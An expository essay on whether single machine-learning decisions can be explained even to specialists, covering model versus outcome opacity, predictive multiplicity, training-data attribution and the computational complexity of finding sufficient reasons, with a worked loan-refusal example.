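# Opacity in machine-learning decisions: can a single decision be explained, even to experts?

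## Models, decisions and explanations: the background

In machine learning, a model is opaque to someone who cannot understand how it works or cannot say why it gave a particular result. Opacity causes most concern when the result is a decision about a person, as when a bank's software turns down a loan application or a hospital's software puts a patient low on the list for further tests. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develop methods for explaining models and their results. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether these methods succeed. Their dispute is confused partly because it does not separate the problem of understanding a model in general from the problem of explaining why it decided a particular case as it did.

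### How a model reaches a decision

A lender wants to know which applicants will repay. It has records of past borrowers, and it describes each borrower and each new applicant by a list of numbers, such as income, existing debt and years left before retirement. Each number is a *feature*. A *model* is a function that takes such a list and returns a score or a decision. In machine learning, an algorithm finds this function by working through the records. Strictly, the algorithm finds a prediction function, but researchers usually call it "the model", as *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) notes.

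The simplest kind of model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. Applicants whose total is above the threshold get the loan. The weights and the threshold are the model's *parameters*, and different values for them would give a different function. *Training* is the search for good values. The algorithm starts with arbitrary values, computes predictions for the past borrowers, measures how far these are from what the borrowers did, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this, often many thousands of times. Nobody writes the final rule, but people shape it by choosing the features, the records and the measure of error.

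Every possible applicant can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each feature. The model divides this space into a region of approvals and a region of refusals, and the surface between them is the *decision boundary*. For a weighted sum, the boundary is flat, which means a straight line with two features and a plane with three. The lender can see from the weights that more income, for example, always helps, and by how much. A *neural network*, the kind of model behind most of the worry about opacity, has a boundary that can bend almost anywhere. It consists of layers of small units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, puts the sum through a fixed curve and passes the result on. With several layers, the effect of one feature can depend on the values of all the others. More income may raise one applicant's score and lower another's,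 and there may be no single weight in the middle of the network that stands for income or for debt.

When a weighted sum rejects an application, a person can see why by looking at the model. Much the same was true of older programs that ran on hand-written rules. MYCIN, an early-1970s research system for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. With a neural network, people often rely instead on a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the decision. Typically, an analyst makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and summarises the pattern. The summary may assign each feature a share of the outcome or give a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome.

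An analyst can use these methods without looking at any of the model's parameters, so they are easy to apply to almost any model. But this also leaves open whether the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it identifies what actually produced the outcome. People's explanations of their own decisions raise the same doubt. Many people are good at rationalising what they have already decided, as Besold and Uckelman (2018) remark in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, and others do not usually accept these rationalisations as adequate explanations.

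### Opaque to whom, and when

The most widely cited definition of opacity comes from a debate about computer simulation. The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, replied that they do raise new ones, because no human can examine and justify every step between a simulation's starting assumptions and its output. He calls a process *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at time t if X does not know at t every "epistemically relevant" element of the process (every element relevant to knowledge). The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of these elements.

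Both versions refer to a knower, so "this model is opaque" is incomplete unless it specifies to whom. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, finds this relativity at two levels. First, individuals differ in how much they know about a process and, because they want different things from it, over which of its elements matter, often with no common standard to settle the question. (Humphreys's example is a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to keep.) Second, humans share limits on how much information they can take in and how complex it can be. Greif reads "essential" opacity modestly, to mean that a given kind of knower has no realistic means of getting past its limits, even though a different kind might have no such trouble.

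The definition also specifies a time, because opacity can change. An engineer who cannot follow a model in March may follow it in June, because she has studied it or because somebody has invented a better tool. Humphreys gives the example of equations that scientists can solve only numerically, by computer. He says that if mathematicians found a new class of functions that solved the equations exactly, the opacity of the relation between the model and its application would disappear. An old report that experts cannot explain some kind of model may therefore be out of date. Essential opacity does not depend on the time, and it is harder to establish because failed attempts to understand a model do not show that understanding it is impossible.

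The weak point in the definition is the phrase "epistemically relevant". An engineer with access to a neural network can print out every parameter and every intermediate sum behind a refusal. If those are the relevant elements, nothing about the refusal is opaque to her, which hardly anyone would accept. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem: a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and it is hard to see how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. The engineer's printout likewise lacks a description at the level at which people ask their questions. Greif compares the parts of an ordinary scientific model to brushstrokes in a picture, where one stroke may already depict something, and the computational parts of a computer model to letters of the alphabet, which have no such meaning on their own.

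Later definitions changed to address this difficulty. Durán and Formanek (2018), whom *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) quotes with approval, ask whether the agent can access and survey all the steps of the *justification* for a result, rather than all the elements of the process. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys later described deep neural networks as "representationally" opaque. He meant, in part, that nobody can tell how such a model represents the thing it makes predictions about.

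In her 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity, and much of the later literature starts from her account. The first is secrecy. A company or state agency may keep its model to itself to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code, let alone a table of weights. The third is a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematics and human reasoning. Training adjusts many parameters at once, over what may be thousands of features, to improve accuracy, and ordinarily nothing in the procedure favours a result that a person could put into words.

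A court order or an audit can deal with secrecy, and teaching or hiring a specialist can deal with lack of skill. None of these remedies resolves the mismatch, so it is the only one of the three problems that expertise doesn't remove. An outside specialist may also run into secrecy, but giving her the files solves that problem. Even with the files, she may be unable to say why in general the network maps an input to its output (*inference-opacity*) or how the training data led to these parameters (*training-opacity*).

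It is less clear how deep the mismatch goes. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) follows Burrell in tying opacity to users as well as to systems. It claims that even people competent to understand a model may fail in practice because it has too many nodes, connections and weights to go through. This is easy to accept, but size cannot be the only cause, since a telephone directory is long but transparent. The paper also claims that systems will often be opaque in principle, even to these people, because they form their own models of the patterns in the data. That would matter more for whether experts can explain decisions, but it needs more support than the fact that a machine found the patterns. A machine can also find the weights in a weighted sum of three features, and that result is easy to follow.

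### One refusal and three questions

Suppose now that the lender's model is very small. It has three yes/no features, each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the lender approves a loan if at least two are 1.

| Feature | Meaning of 1 | The applicant's value |
|---|---|---|
| I | Sufficient income | 0 |
| D | Low debt | 0 |
| A | More than ten years to retirement | 0 |

The applicant has I=0, D=0 and A=0, and the lender refuses her.

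Real credit models are far larger than this rule, which is clear to anyone who has read it. The rule is a useful example because it can be stated completely in one sentence, so a reader can easily check a proposed explanation of the refusal against it. This is harder with a network of a million weights. The rule is still opaque to the applicant, but only because it has been kept secret from her.

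In Besold and Uckelman's view, whether a reply explains a decision depends on what the asker already knows and what she means to do with the answer. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant and, when she asks why, replies that the algorithm's output was "no". The reply is true and is a reason of a sort, but they compare it to telling a child "because I said so". They also give the example of a red car. It may be red because it reflects light of certain wavelengths, because someone painted it, or because the dealer had no other colour when the owner came to buy, and all of these may be true at once. A pupil in a physics class wants to hear about the wavelengths, while a friend who knows that the owner usually prefers other colours wants to hear about the dealer.

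The applicant may want to know what produced the decision: which features the model used, what values they had in her case, and how the model combined them. Or she may want to know what would change the decision. She may then care little about how the model works and mainly want to know whether to pay off a credit card before she applies again. Advice on how to obtain a different outcome is called *recourse*, and it can be sound even if it leaves out much of what happened inside the model.

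Besold and Uckelman's account of explanation leans towards this practical need. They require a reason to be relevant to the purpose of the question and to leave the hearer able to act in a more informed way, but it need not be strictly true so long as it approximates the truth. Context can settle which of several true reasons the asker wants, as with the car, but it cannot make a false account of what produced the refusal true. An approximation good enough to guide her next application could still be wrong about what counted in this one, so a reply might meet Besold and Uckelman's requirements without being faithful.

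The applicant may instead be challenging the lender to show that the decision was right. Even a complete account of the rule would not show this. The lender can list the three features and her values for them, and she can still reply that being close to retirement shouldn't count against anyone. She is asking for a *justification*, meaning the reasons that make a decision right, whether or not they produced it. Tim Miller makes a similar distinction in his survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), where a justification shows why a decision is good but need not describe how it was made.

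Writers differ over what a justification must show. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports one definition in which an explanation describes how the system arrived at a prediction, while a justification gives reasons to believe the prediction is correct. Lawyers usually want more. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), drawing on the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri, takes a justification to show that the decision is "right" and "just". In the loan case, suppose that people with the applicant's features really do default more often. The lender then has grounds for believing its prediction, but it still owes her an answer on whether it may use nearness to retirement at all.

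*The Case Against Explainability* also treats explanation as part of justification, whereas on Miller's usage a justification can stand without any account of the process. Which usage fits better seems to depend on the kind of decision. A tax bill is right if the sum is right, however the clerk got there. But a judge who reaches the correct verdict by tossing a coin has not decided the case properly, and the losing party can fairly demand that the judgment give the judge's actual reasons. Refusing a loan probably lies between the two. Under European data-protection guidance, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes it, the decision-maker should explain both the process, meaning how it built and uses the applicant's profile, and the justification, meaning why it considers those categories of data pertinent.

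## Opacity of the model and opacity of the single outcome

Knowing how a model works in general may not help a manager who has to act on one result. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, imagines an algorithm that rates an employee's performance as "very bad", which means the employee will probably lose their job. The manager may know that the algorithm generally uses factors such as the number of emails sent and customer surveys, but before firing anyone would want to know which considerations it used this time. XAI researchers call an account of a model's general pattern a *global* explanation and an account of one output a *local* explanation, and a person can have either without the other.

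### Two definitions and four cases

A model is opaque to a person if she cannot understand how the features affect the decision across the range of possible cases (*model opacity*). An outcome is opaque to her if she cannot say why the model decided that particular case as it did (*outcome opacity*). Both depend on the person and the time, as in Humphreys's definition. Secrecy or lack of skill could cause either, so from here on we assume that the person is a specialist who has all the files.

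The model is a function f that gives a decision f(x) for every case x. Understanding the model means grasping f as a whole, while explaining an outcome means saying why f(x₀) came out as it did for one case x₀. The first doesn't necessarily include the second, even though x₀ is one of the cases that f covers. Someone who has f can compute f(x₀) correctly and still have no reason to offer that a person could take in. The model and the outcome can each be opaque or not, which gives four possible combinations.

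| System and case | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three-feature loan rule; applicant with I=0, D=0, A=0 | Clear | Clear |
| Linear text classifier with 10,000 known weights; a long review | Clear | Opaque |
| Large network behind a rule that refuses minors; applicant aged 16 | Opaque | Clear |
| The same system; an adult applicant | Opaque | Opaque |

The loan rule needs little comment: it requires two 1s, and this applicant has none.

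The text classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It has a weight for each of 10,000 words, adds up the weights of the words that occur in a review, and labels the review positive if the sum is above zero. The specialist can look up how much any word raises or lowers the sum, and this amount is the same in every review. Suppose a long review contains 400 of these words. The 210 words with positive weights add up to +40 and the 190 with negative weights to −39, so the sum is +1 and the label is "positive". If no weight is larger than 0.5, removing any one word would leave the label unchanged. Removing a handful of the stronger positive words would reverse it, and many different handfuls would have this effect. The specialist can list all 400 weights, but nobody can hold that complete account in mind. She can also say that the positive words outweighed the negative ones, but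 that is true of every review the classifier labels positive.

Søgaard (2024) uses a similar example in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. When a short review contains four positive words and two negative ones, "these four outweigh those two" is a crude but adequate explanation. As reviews get longer, the list of words becomes too long to hold in short-term memory. Søgaard draws a different conclusion from this, that a sufficiently large linear classifier is itself opaque, in which case my second row would belong with the fourth.

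Whether he is right depends on what it takes to understand a model. The philosopher John Zerilli, whose view Søgaard discusses, calls a model "fathomable" if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and merely "intelligible" if she can only inspect it part by part. He counts large linear models as intelligible. Søgaard objects that linearity is a poor test, since a rule that reports "confident" whenever a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2 is nonlinear but easy to follow. That seems correct, but inspecting a model part by part is still different from taking it in whole, and the classifier is clear only in the first sense.

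The distinction between model and outcome does not depend on this choice. When the same classifier labels a review in which it recognises only three words, "dull", "slow" and "good", the specialist can explain the label in a sentence. Because the model is the same, no grade for its transparency can determine whether a particular outcome has a short explanation.

In the third case, the lender's system refuses every applicant under 18 and passes all the others to a large neural network. It refuses a 16-year-old because of her age. The network never processes her application, so nobody has to understand the network to explain the refusal. The philosopher Kathleen Creel makes the general point in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. She writes that the parts of a model may be prohibitively complex while a few paths from input to output remain easy to follow, such as one that immediately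 produces an error message. She accepts that analysts may assess individual predictions separately from the whole model, but adds that "one cannot stand in for the other".

The applicant's decision comes from the whole system, which is opaque even though one part of it is a simple rule added to a complicated model. A network could also learn an equivalent rule by itself, such as refusing everyone with no income. The specialist would then have to establish that the network applies the rule without exception, which is much harder than reading a written rule.

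The 16-year-old's explanation also covers only her current refusal. Nobody can tell her whether she will get the loan once she turns 18, because the network decides from then on. That puts her in the fourth case, with the adult whom the network refuses today. The specialist has a printout like the engineer's for the adult's refusal, but can't give a reason for it.

### What the published distinctions leave out

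Philosophers have divided opacity in several other ways, often with scientific uses of models in mind. Søgaard distinguishes inference-opacity, which concerns why, in general, a network maps an input to its output, from training-opacity, which concerns how, in general, its parameters resulted from the training data.

To show that these are separate, Søgaard asks the reader to imagine a network trained on many examples and an untrained one whose random starting values happen to match the trained network's values exactly. This is extremely unlikely but possible. The second network has no training history, yet it is just as hard to understand as the first. Conversely, he notes that a network with only two parameters is still training-opaque if nobody recorded the order in which it received its examples.

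Both of Søgaard's definitions contain the words "in general". They could mean that experts cannot state the overall pattern, in which case inference-opacity is model opacity. They could also mean that experts cannot explain the typical output, which would be outcome opacity across most cases. Neither reading is about one identified case. If most applicants are adults, the lender's system is inference-opaque on both readings, but the minor's refusal is still perfectly clear. Søgaard argues from the difficulty of explaining one long review to a conclusion about the classifier, and the definition does not make that step explicit.

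The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes how-opacity, which concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, from what-opacity, which concerns what it has learned. For instance, a physicist may know that a network reliably separates two kinds of particle collision without knowing which property of the collisions it has learned to detect. Søgaard considers this distinction only loosely related to his own. Boge holds that what-opacity is unique to deep networks, but researchers commonly find inference-opacity in other kinds of model too, so the two notions are not exactly the same.

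Both of Boge's notions concern the model. Suppose an analyst overcomes what-opacity in a credit network and establishes that it has learned to detect irregular income. This shows that irregular income can affect the network's decisions, but an applicant with irregular income and heavy debt still does not know whether her income, her debt or only the combination led to her refusal.

Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. She argues that a person can have any one of these without the others, and that each exposes different faults. Cosmologists found coding errors that their field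 had not noticed when they compared two standard software packages that should have given the same results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and inspecting the algorithm or the code would not reveal these errors.

Run transparency concerns a single occasion, but it is not enough by itself to remove outcome opacity. It does cover a problem that the other taxonomies miss. Suppose an applicant under the three-feature rule has sufficient income and low debt, but a clerk records her income as insufficient. The rule receives I=0, D=1, A=0 and refuses her. The rule is clear, and so is the explanation that she had only one 1, but she has no loan because of the clerk's mistake. In the case of the adult, by contrast, the hardware may have worked perfectly, the data may be correct and the log may record every operation, and the specialist still can't say why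 the network refused. On Creel's account, the specialist lacks functional transparency, which again is knowledge of the whole.

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen 2022) is the published account closest to the single case. Vaassen defines an AI system as opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Grasping one means, roughly, knowing what caused the outcome and how the outcome would change if the causes did. Opacity therefore comes in degrees, and Vaassen says explicitly that someone may understand how a system produced some outcomes but not others. He also allows that a true causal explanation may be useless. Telling the applicant which numbered nodes in the lender's network had activated which others, for example, would not help her.

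This fits the minor and the adult well, but it still measures the degree of opacity of the system, not of a single decision. If a specialist can explain 99 refusals out of 100, the system is nearly transparent by this measure, even though the specialist can't explain the remaining refusal to the applicant who received it.

Vaassen's purpose also leads him away from explaining past decisions. His main example is GOV-1, an imaginary algorithm that selects candidates for all government jobs. It is fair and more reliable than any alternative, and rejected candidates can demand a second assessment by other means. He objects that a student who hopes for such a job cannot know whether to work for high grades or go on an exchange programme, so the algorithm's opacity keeps her from planning her life. To plan, she needs to know patterns that hold across many circumstances. Vaassen sets aside fragile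 ones, such as a tiny advantage that only white women with a foreign law degree get from having no numerals in their Twitter handle.

That is sensible for planning. But someone who asks why GOV-1 rejected her last month may be the woman with the foreign law degree, and her case may have been so close that the numerals decided it. The true explanation would then include the fragile pattern, which a report of the robust patterns would leave out. Advice for future applicants and an explanation of one past outcome can require different facts about the same model.

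### When chance in training decides the case

The lender could easily have ended up with a different model, because training depends partly on chance. The starting values are arbitrary, the order of the records is usually random, and training often uses *dropout*, which switches off random units of the network along the way. The software generates these choices from a number called the *random seed*, and a different seed gives a different network. When equally accurate models decide the same case differently, this is called *predictive multiplicity*.

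Even simple rules can show this. Instead of the three-feature rule, a lender could use a rule that approves only applicants with sufficient income, and all of them. The two rules agree on every applicant except those with I=0, D=1, A=1, whom only the three-feature rule approves, and those with I=1, D=0, A=0, whom only the income rule approves. If these two groups are equally large and repay at the same rate, both rules make the same number of errors, so the lender can't use accuracy to choose between them. Yet the choice determines whether each applicant in these groups is approved.

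Such conflicts are to be expected wherever models make mistakes. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that the errors of an imperfect model could in principle fall on different people. If two models each get 100 out of 1,000 yes/no decisions wrong, both are 90 per cent accurate, but they may disagree on anywhere from 0 to 200 people, depending on how far their errors overlap.

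How often equally accurate models give conflicting answers about a single case varies widely in practice. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained networks to make diagnoses from five kinds of medical image. For each kind of image and each of four network designs, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Of these 1,000 networks, all but two were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. Yet the 50 copies of one design gave conflicting diagnoses for 1.2 per cent of cases on images of blood cells, and those of another design did so for 50 per cent of cases on breast ultrasounds. When the copies conflict on a patient, they write, the prediction is "ultimately determined by a random seed".

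The 50 per cent figure counts a case as unstable if even one of the 50 networks disagrees with the rest, so it is not the chance that retraining would change a given patient's diagnosis. A theoretical result that Lockfisch and colleagues cite gives a better idea of that chance. If networks' confidence matches how often they are right, two independently trained copies disagree about as often as either of them errs, so a network with 15 per cent errors would disagree with a retrained copy on roughly 15 per cent of cases. "Statistically indistinguishable" is also a weaker claim than "equally accurate". With one design, the accuracies on breast ultrasounds differed by up to 16 per cent and the test still could not distinguish the networks, so some of the disagreement may come from networks that are less accurate.

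Lockfisch and colleagues found the instability concentrated in cases that the networks often get wrong, though some patients received the same wrong diagnosis from every copy. They also compared a smaller and a larger version of one design. The larger version was more stable where it was more accurate. On breast ultrasounds, accuracy rose from 84.7 to 89.1 per cent and the share of stable cases rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger version brought no gain in accuracy and hardly any in overall stability, but about 5 per cent of cases switched between stable and unstable, so an upgrade that isn't more accurate can shift the instability to other patients.

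Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, compared the effects of different sources of chance in training. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source in each pool: the starting weights, the order of the data or the dropout pattern. From each pool they kept the networks whose accuracy was within a small tolerance of the best, and measured *ambiguity*, the share of test cases on which at least two of these networks disagree. Varying the starting weights often produced the most disagreement, even though fewer of those networks were accurate enough to be kept. The data were spoken letters, handwritten digits, simulated waveforms and small pictures, so the experiment is much more informative about training than about how many loan applicants would be affected.

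In the same experiment, Apicella and colleagues also took pairs of networks that gave the same answer on the same case, used several methods to score how much each feature had contributed, and checked how many of the top features the two networks shared. They found that networks of similar accuracy could reach the same answer with different top features. This suggests but does not prove that the networks had different grounds for their answers, since, as the researchers acknowledge, the scores may not reflect what happens inside the networks. The two loan rules give a clearer example. Both refuse the applicant with three 0s, but her debt and age play a part only under the three-feature rule, so the lender could switch rules and she would get the same refusal for different reasons.

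### Does an explanation of one model answer "why me?"

Suppose the lender explains the refusal faithfully, and the applicant then learns that half of the equally accurate models would have approved her. She may feel that the lender has not explained why this happened to her.

The lender can reasonably reply that only the model in use produced the decision. The other models never processed her application, and most of them don't exist. A judge's honest reasons explain a ruling even if another judge would have ruled differently. Similarly, a faithful account of the deployed model explains its outcome, and predictive multiplicity does not make that account false.

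I think the reply succeeds about outcome opacity. An outcome is not opaque merely because another model would have produced a different one. The three-feature rule is completely clear, and its result for an applicant with I=1, D=0, A=0 is easy to explain. The result is also arbitrary, because the equally accurate income rule gives a different one.

But an applicant who asks "why me?" may also want to know why the lender used a model that refuses her rather than one that approves her. She can't learn this from any account of the deployed model. If the lender picked a random seed and kept whatever model came out, there was no reason. She may also want a justification, which multiplicity weakens. "Your income is too low" suggests that her income marks her as a bad risk, but if equally accurate models disagree about her, the lender has weak grounds for thinking so in her case. The explanation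 can be faithful to the model and still make the decision seem better founded than it was.

The lender might try to remove the arbitrariness by fixing its procedure in advance, always using seed 0 and always choosing the most accurate model on a set test. Then there is only one model that it could have chosen. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) questions whether such a procedure resolves the conflict or merely hides it. The paper treats the model as a random variable that depends on which sample of records the developer happened to draw. If a few different people had borrowed from the lender in past years, the same procedure would have produced another model, and perhaps another decision about this applicant.

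A more useful response is to tell people how much their outcome depended on the choice of model. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose an *individual conflict ratio*, which the developer calculates by retraining the model several times and measuring how far the resulting models disagree about one person. They read the European Union's AI Act as requiring developers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. They also argue that models that disagree strongly about a person cannot make a reliable prediction about her, however accurate they are on average. Case law has yet to settle that reading of the Act, but either way a conflict ratio would give the applicant information that she cannot get from any explanation of the deployed model alone.

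### Tracing an outcome to training examples

Another way to explain a single outcome is to point to the past cases behind it. In Søgaard's illustration, a doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer. The lender could likewise tell the applicant that its model rejected her application mainly because certain past borrowers who resembled her had defaulted. Researchers call this kind of explanation *training data attribution*.

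The most direct method is to delete one past borrower from the records, train again and see what happens to the applicant's score. Write s(D, r) for her score from a model trained on records D with random choices r. The influence of borrower z is then

s(D, r) − s(D without z, r).

Training changes the parameters most when the current network makes a large error. Suppose that two past borrowers are almost identical and both defaulted. The record that the algorithm reaches first corrects most of the error, so the second changes the network little. If the order were reversed, most of the change would be attributed to the other borrower. Søgaard explains more generally that attributions to training examples are unreliable because which examples produce an error depends on the state of the network when it processes them. Two networks with different starting values will therefore respond to different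 examples, even if they receive the same data in the same order.

Retraining a large network for every past borrower would take far too much computation, so analysts estimate influence with faster methods, the best known of which are influence functions, TracIn and TRAK. *f-INE* (2025) reports that all three give inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changes. In one test with images of handwritten digits, the two orders differed only in the position of two examples. The paper concludes that if the scores are inconsistent, nobody can count on removing the highest-scoring examples to change the model predictably.

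One way out is to predict how the whole distribution of outputs over possible training runs depends on the data, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. In the notation above, they let r vary and predict how the distribution of scores changes when z is removed. This can reveal effects that an average conceals, because a record might raise the applicant's score in half of the runs and lower it in the other half, leaving the mean unchanged. The change in the distribution is better defined than the effect on a single run, but it describes the lender's training procedure. The applicant was refused by one network from one run, so the lender's reply to "why me?" applies here as well: the other runs did not decide her case.

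The instability has limits. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studies models for tabular data that are pretrained on many artificial tasks. It compares attributions across seeds and stages of training and reports stability scores between 0.70 and 0.85 for individual tasks, depending on the method. When it groups the tasks by the mechanism that generated them, the scores rise to between 0.72 and 0.91. This makes sense if much of the instability comes from credit shifting between near-duplicates, since such shifts leave a group's total unchanged. A lender might therefore be able to attribute a refusal more reliably to a class of past borrowers than to any one of them, though results for artificial tasks may not carry over to credit records.

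*From Behavior to Provenance* notes that influence functions and TracIn can each give reproducible answers and still disagree about which tasks mattered, because they define training data's influence on a model differently. An applicant who received conflicting attributions from the two methods could not resolve the disagreement by having the lender run both again.

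## Why a single decision can resist explanation by specialists

The specialist cannot say why the network refused the adult, even though she has every file she could ask for. Some writers attribute this to the size of the network. Others attribute it to the amount of computing needed to find a reason, or to the lack of human words for what the network responds to.

### Size

According to the argument from size, an explanation has to be something a person can take in, and people can keep only a few items in mind at once. Some outcomes, like the label on the 400-word review, depend on far more items than that, and none of them dominates. Any explanation short enough to take in then leaves out most of what produced the outcome.

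Søgaard argues that, of the properties commonly blamed for opacity, only size is enough by itself to make a model inference-opaque. To test a property, he adds it to a model that is already transparent, such as a small decision tree (a nest of if-else questions) or a small Naive Bayes classifier (a weighted sum whose weights come straight from counts in the records), and asks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing properties from a network would be a worse test, because a network may be opaque for several reasons at once and could stay opaque after one was removed.

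| Property added | Inference-opaque? | Training-opaque? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity: values on a sliding scale, not just yes or no | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: a decision boundary that isn't flat | No | No |
| Instrumentality: internal quantities with no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality: training on small batches, one after another | No | Yes, unless their order provably makes no difference |

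No one could follow a decision tree with a million nested questions. Its individual parameters still reflect simple statistics of the records, so size does not produce training-opacity. Most of the "no" verdicts rest on small models that have the property in question and remain easy to follow. For example, small Naive Bayes classifiers are continuous, and small trees are nonlinear, as are simple tax schedules. On instrumentality, Søgaard compares a network's hidden units to mass, which is volume times density, and says a small tree would not become opaque if one of its questions were about mass.

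The test considers these properties one at a time, so one could object that deep networks have them all together. Søgaard replies that some networks lack one or more of them. He also points to online random forests, which are collections of decision trees that learn from a stream of records. These are both instrumental and incremental, yet small ones are transparent. He has found no small inference-opaque model in the literature and conjectures that none exist.

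A decision may be hard to explain even when the program that makes it is short and has no learned parameters. Suppose a program stores a loan applicant's record as a ring of 64 bits and updates every bit at once, 1,000 times. If a bit's left neighbour is 0, the bit becomes 1 when it or its right neighbour is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the left neighbour is 1, these results are reversed. The program approves the loan if the first bit is 1 after the last step. Mathematicians call this update rule Rule 30, and its output looks random. If the program refuses an applicant, the only full account anyone can give her may be the list of all 64,000 bit updates. Nobody knows a general shortcut to the result, though nobody has proved that there is none.

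Søgaard's own example of a chained calculation is much easier to follow. If x is above 30, the first step turns it into 3x + 4. If the result is above 15, the second step multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. Otherwise, each step leaves the number unchanged. The two steps can be combined into one rule that leaves numbers up to 15 as they are, turns numbers above 15 and up to 30 into 4x + 3, and turns larger numbers into 12x + 19.

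Søgaard could defend the conjecture by saying that a specialist knows why, in general, the scrambling program maps inputs to outputs, because she knows the rule. The program would then not be inference-opaque, but its refusals would be, so a model's small size does not guarantee that anyone can explain a single outcome. Alternatively, he could count the program's steps as part of its size, since he already says that only long chains of nonlinear steps are hard to follow. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives a procedure for turning any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates into an equivalent neural network. If we unroll the program and convert it this way, it becomes a network with more than 64,000 units, which is not small.

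The length of the run doesn't fully explain the difficulty either. A program that adds 1 to its input a million times runs for longer, yet one line is enough to explain its output. A specialist cannot explain a decision when no account of it is much shorter than the run, and she cannot find out whether such an account exists by counting parameters or steps. How far trained networks resemble the scrambling program is an empirical question. Søgaard notes that they often learn nearly linear functions, which shallow networks can imitate closely. This suggests that many of them are easier to summarise than their size implies.

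### Computation

Even if a short reason for a decision exists, finding it may take too long. If a good explanation must name features that were enough for the outcome and include nothing superfluous, then for some models every known method of finding one takes time that can grow exponentially with the number of features. Nobody will find the reasons for some of these models' decisions, whatever computer they use.

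Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, make the idea of "enough" exact. Take a model f, a case x and a set S of features. S fixes the outcome if

f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every possible case z.

A set of features S fixes the outcome for an input x if the outcome stays the same whenever the features in S keep their values from x, whatever values the other features take. S is a *sufficient reason* if it fixes the outcome and no smaller subset of S does.

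The refused applicant has I=0, D=0 and A=0, and the lender approves anyone with at least two 1s. If her income and debt stay at 0, she can have at most one 1, so the lender refuses her whatever the value of A. If only her income stays at 0, the other two could both be 1, and she would get the loan. So {I, D} is a sufficient reason, and so are {I, A} and {D, A} by the same argument. No feature belongs to all three sets, which matches the fact that changing any one of her 0s would still leave her without a loan.

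The number of sufficient reasons grows with the number of features. Suppose a lender has 21 yes/no features and approves applicants with at least eleven 1s. An applicant with all 0s has 352,716 sufficient reasons for being denied, one for every choice of eleven features. This rule is as easy to understand as the three-feature one, but a lender that reports a single reason leaves out 352,715 others that are just as good.

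Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. A problem counts as feasible if it can be solved in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For an *NP-complete* problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method always finds one quickly. For a *coNP-complete* problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample, but no known method always confirms quickly that none exists. *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems would, on the usual assumptions, stay hard even for a machine that solved NP problems instantly. Barceló and colleagues established most of the results for single cases, and Bassan and colleagues added results for the whole model.

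| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a set fixes one outcome | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest set that fixes one outcome | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find the smallest set that fixes the outcome in every case | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |

To find the smallest set of features that guarantees a linear model's decision, an analyst ranks the features by how strongly each pushes towards the actual outcome, then adds them from the top until the rest can no longer change it. A decision tree allows no such ranking, so the analyst may have to search a vast number of sets. For a neural network, even checking whether one set guarantees the outcome is hard. If 40 yes/no features are free to vary, there are over a trillion combinations of values to rule out.

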